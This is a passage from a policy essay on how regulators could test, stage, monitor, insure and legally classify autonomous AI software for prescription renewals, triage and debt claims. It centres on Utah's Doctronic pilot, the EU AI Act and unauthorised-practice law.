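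Such tests usually need simulated patients, who may behave differently from real ones, as they did in the Oxford trial. A simulator should predict results with real patients and pass two other checks that Sivanathan and colleagues propose. Clinicians should be unable to tell its transcripts from real ones, and dangerous illnesses should appear about as often as they do in real life.

Only trials with real patients can show that a simulator predicts real results, and few such trials exist. Of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine up to late 2025, only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real-world data. A cheaper step would be to have the software interview real callers before a nurse takes the call as usual, then compare the two decisions. Nobody would act on the software's advice, so its mistakes would do little harm. Callers with obvious emergencies should still go straight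 to the nurse.

### Staged release

Professionals should start by reviewing every case and cut back only in stages, as in Utah, where a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance to the next stage. A clean record at any stage is stronger evidence when that stage includes more cases.

If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest rate compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

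(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 2,250 | 0.13%, or 1 in 750 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Finding no errors in 250 prescriptions from each of Doctronic's nine drug groups would show that the overall error rate is at most about 1 in 750, but the rate for blood thinners alone could still be as high as 1 in 83.

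The rule also holds only if physicians notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, finding no serious errors in 250 cases is compatible with a serious-error rate of 2%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 50,000 cases instead of 30,000.

A developer could fairly object that this requirement is too strict. A system that made one serious error in 20,000 cases would have half the error rate that a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows, yet it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without one. Many small services would never handle that many cases. Regulators should set the number of trial cases according to the possible harm. For example, 250 cases may be enough for vitamin E but are far too few for the blood thinner apixaban.

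### Tracking outcomes

In the last stage, professionals check only a sample of cases, which can easily miss rare errors. Suppose 10,000 cases contain 10 serious errors, and reviewers check a tenth of the cases. Each error has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance of missing all 10 is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. If reviewers check only 5%, the lowest share that Doctronic's agreement allows, the chance rises to 60%.

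Sampling works much better if reviewers concentrate on the cases most likely to contain errors. Suppose eight of the ten errors were among 1,000 renewals of riskier drugs. If reviewers checked 500 of those renewals and 500 of the other 9,000, they would still do 1,000 reviews, but the chance of missing all ten errors would fall below 1%.

The operator should also find out what happened to people afterwards. A triage service could count how many patients it told to stay home were in hospital within three days. A debt service could count the judgments that courts later set aside. In its pilots for first treatments, Utah requires companies to report severe adverse events within 24 hours, after which physicians resume reviewing every case.

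The company never learns of many harms, though, because patients go elsewhere and debtors simply pay. Some patients would have ended up in hospital whatever the software advised. A reliable check therefore needs hospital or court records and a comparison with similar people who used a professional.

### Retesting after each model change

A new version of a model can be better on average but worse at one kind of case, and by default it may weigh missed problems against false alarms differently. Before releasing a new version, the operator should run it on a fixed set of cases that the developer has never seen. The set might need as many as 430 emergencies to give the operator an 80% chance of noticing that the share of emergencies detected had fallen from 95% to 90%.

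The operator also has to know when the model has changed. A draft law in Utah would make hospitals record which version of each AI tool they run, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

Slow retesting could keep people on a worse model. OpenAI's latest model scored about twice as high on Harvey's legal benchmark as the one it had released two months earlier, so a year's delay would have put clients at some disadvantage. But automated tests on written cases can be quick, so an operator could run them on every version and return to closer human review only if the results had noticeably changed.

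### A named party who is liable and insured

Someone who can make the software safer should have to compensate the people it harms. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Regulators can check this condition by reading the terms and the insurance policy, which should cover decisions that no human reviewed.

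Holding doctors individually liable can distort their judgment. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share rose to 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms. Doctors who expect juries to react this way may follow the software to protect themselves, even when they think it is wrong.

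Utah's draft law would treat whoever controls an autonomous system, including its developer, as a healthcare provider. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of the controllers. Heavy liability might keep useful services off the market, and patients harmed by their absence could not sue. Malpractice law partly accounts for this because it requires reasonable care rather than perfection.

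### The best professional, the usual one, or no help

These conditions limit the risks, but a regulator must still decide how good the software has to be. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the best professional makes 5 serious errors, a typical hurried one makes 10, the software makes 15, and people with no help make 40. The software is then worse than either professional but much better than no help.

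Whether the software reduces harm overall depends on who uses it. It adds 5 errors for every 1,000 users who would otherwise have seen the usual professional and prevents 25 for every 1,000 who would have had no help. Total errors therefore fall if more than a sixth of users would otherwise have gone without help.

Better access to care is a serious argument for letting software renew prescriptions. The memorandum from Utah's AI office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and a figure of about 125,000 American deaths a year linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The second figure overstates what easier renewals could achieve, since people also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness.

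The main objection is that "better than nothing" can excuse a lower standard for poorer people. In the example, people with a good doctor would still face 5 errors per 1,000 cases, while people without one would face 15. A government that could cite the software as a substitute would also have less reason to pay for nurses, so the policy would be partly responsible for the shortage used to justify it. This is a strong objection to making the arrangement permanent, but a weaker reason to withhold the software now, because withholding it would leave people who have no care worse off.

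The typical professional is the best standard for judging software wherever one is available, because that is who most users would otherwise consult. Requiring software to match the best professional would hold it to a standard that most professionals don't meet. Where no professional is available, a regulator could accept somewhat worse results, but it should set a maximum error rate for all users. It should also publish results by income and region to show whether the gaps between groups are closing.

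Debt claims need a stricter rule because some errors harm the other side. Software that occasionally overstates the interest owed may still help a supplier who can't afford a lawyer, but it harms the debtor.

### The dispute in Utah over health records

Utah's officials and its doctors have been arguing about which of these standards to use. Doctronic's software can see which prescriptions a patient has filled, but not the doctor's records. Those might include recent test results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a note that a specialist had stopped the drug. The memorandum considers three options:

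- **Option A:** The software may renew a prescription only if it can retrieve the patient's records or the patient accepts a free remote appointment.
- **Option B:** The software recommends retrieving the records or booking an appointment, but the patient can refuse both. The company records the reason.
- **Option C:** The rules stay as they are.

The office recommended Option B. It argued that Option A would shut out some of the people who need the service most. It also noted that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah already lets pharmacists give emergency refills without consulting the prescriber or the patient's full records. The office conceded that these comparisons are imperfect. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and past records are most useful in long-term illness.

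The case for Option B over Option A has weaknesses. People without a regular doctor could use Option A's free appointment, so the rule would mainly exclude those who refused it. The office also says the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, and the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to that drug.

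The same document also proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, another drug that reduces clotting. That is stricter than Option B and suggests a better rule, which would require records or recent tests for drugs whose safety depends on them and only encourage them for the rest.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the medical board's call to suspend the program. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and fair. The College wrote that agreement between the software and physicians does not by itself prove safety, and it wants evaluators to look for missed problems, wrongly approved and wrongly refused renewals, and worse results for disadvantaged groups.

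The College also noted that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening illness. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups.

The College is right about agreement rates, and Utah could collect most of the evidence the College wants without stopping the pilot, while physicians still approve every renewal. Stevens (2026) reported in October, in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, that the state has brought in outside evaluators, which is a partial step in this direction.

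However, like the medical board, the College compares the software with a careful doctor and gives no figures for how often doctors are that careful. It also warns about automation bias, which is a reason to doubt the physician review it wants to keep.

### Prescribing and medical software in American law

American state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. Utah can suspend its own rules for a pilot, but not federal ones. States have traditionally regulated medical professionals, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated medical technology. Doctronic's executives describe their software as part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. They would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

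The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from medical device rules if the professional can independently review the reasons for its advice. Software that replaces the professional doesn't qualify. The Associated Press reported that the FDA has signaled it will not intervene in the Utah pilot, which can therefore continue. But that signal is not a finding that the software is safe, and the agency could change its position.

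Utah published its draft law on 24 November 2026, for the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, software could act without "meaningful review" only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. Meaningful review would require a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with authority to reject it. Reviewing only a sample, reviewing afterwards, or reviewing without enough time to judge the case would not count. By this definition, the second and third phases of Doctronic's pilot would have no meaningful review.

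Other policies and proposals would give software more freedom. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft model law, would recognise autonomous AI as a type of healthcare provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule restricting what such software may do, so that decisions rest on safety data rather than "professional turf wars". Professions sometimes protect their own income, but a supermajority requirement could also block restrictions that the safety data supported.

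### Triage under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies emergency patient triage systems and software that ranks emergency calls as high-risk. It allows these systems but requires their developers to manage risks, keep logs and design the software so that people can oversee, override and stop it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But it does not require a professional to judge each patient, so a triage system could comply and still replace the nurse's judgment.

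The high-risk rules were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, with some deadlines in August 2027, according to Sheppard's *Healthy AI*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Meanwhile, developers of triage software must still follow the EU's existing medical device rules.

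### Unauthorised legal practice

In England, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only some legal work for authorised people and firms. Anyone may sell software that drafts an ordinary contract or a letter demanding payment. Conducting a court case for a client is reserved, so Garfield needed the SRA's authorisation to take debt claims to court. A business that uses software to prepare its own claim doesn't need authorisation.

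American states usually define the practice of law more broadly, and their definitions differ. In 1999, a federal court in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped users complete legal forms, amounted to unauthorised practice. Within months, the Texas legislature changed the definition to exclude software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. Adding a disclaimer can therefore make a product lawful even if its documents are no more reliable than before.

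A lawsuit filed in March 2026 raises the same question about chatbots. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. It is hard to decide who did the legal work, because a chatbot that drafts papers for one person's dispute does much of what a lawyer would do, but the woman was representing herself, which American law allows.
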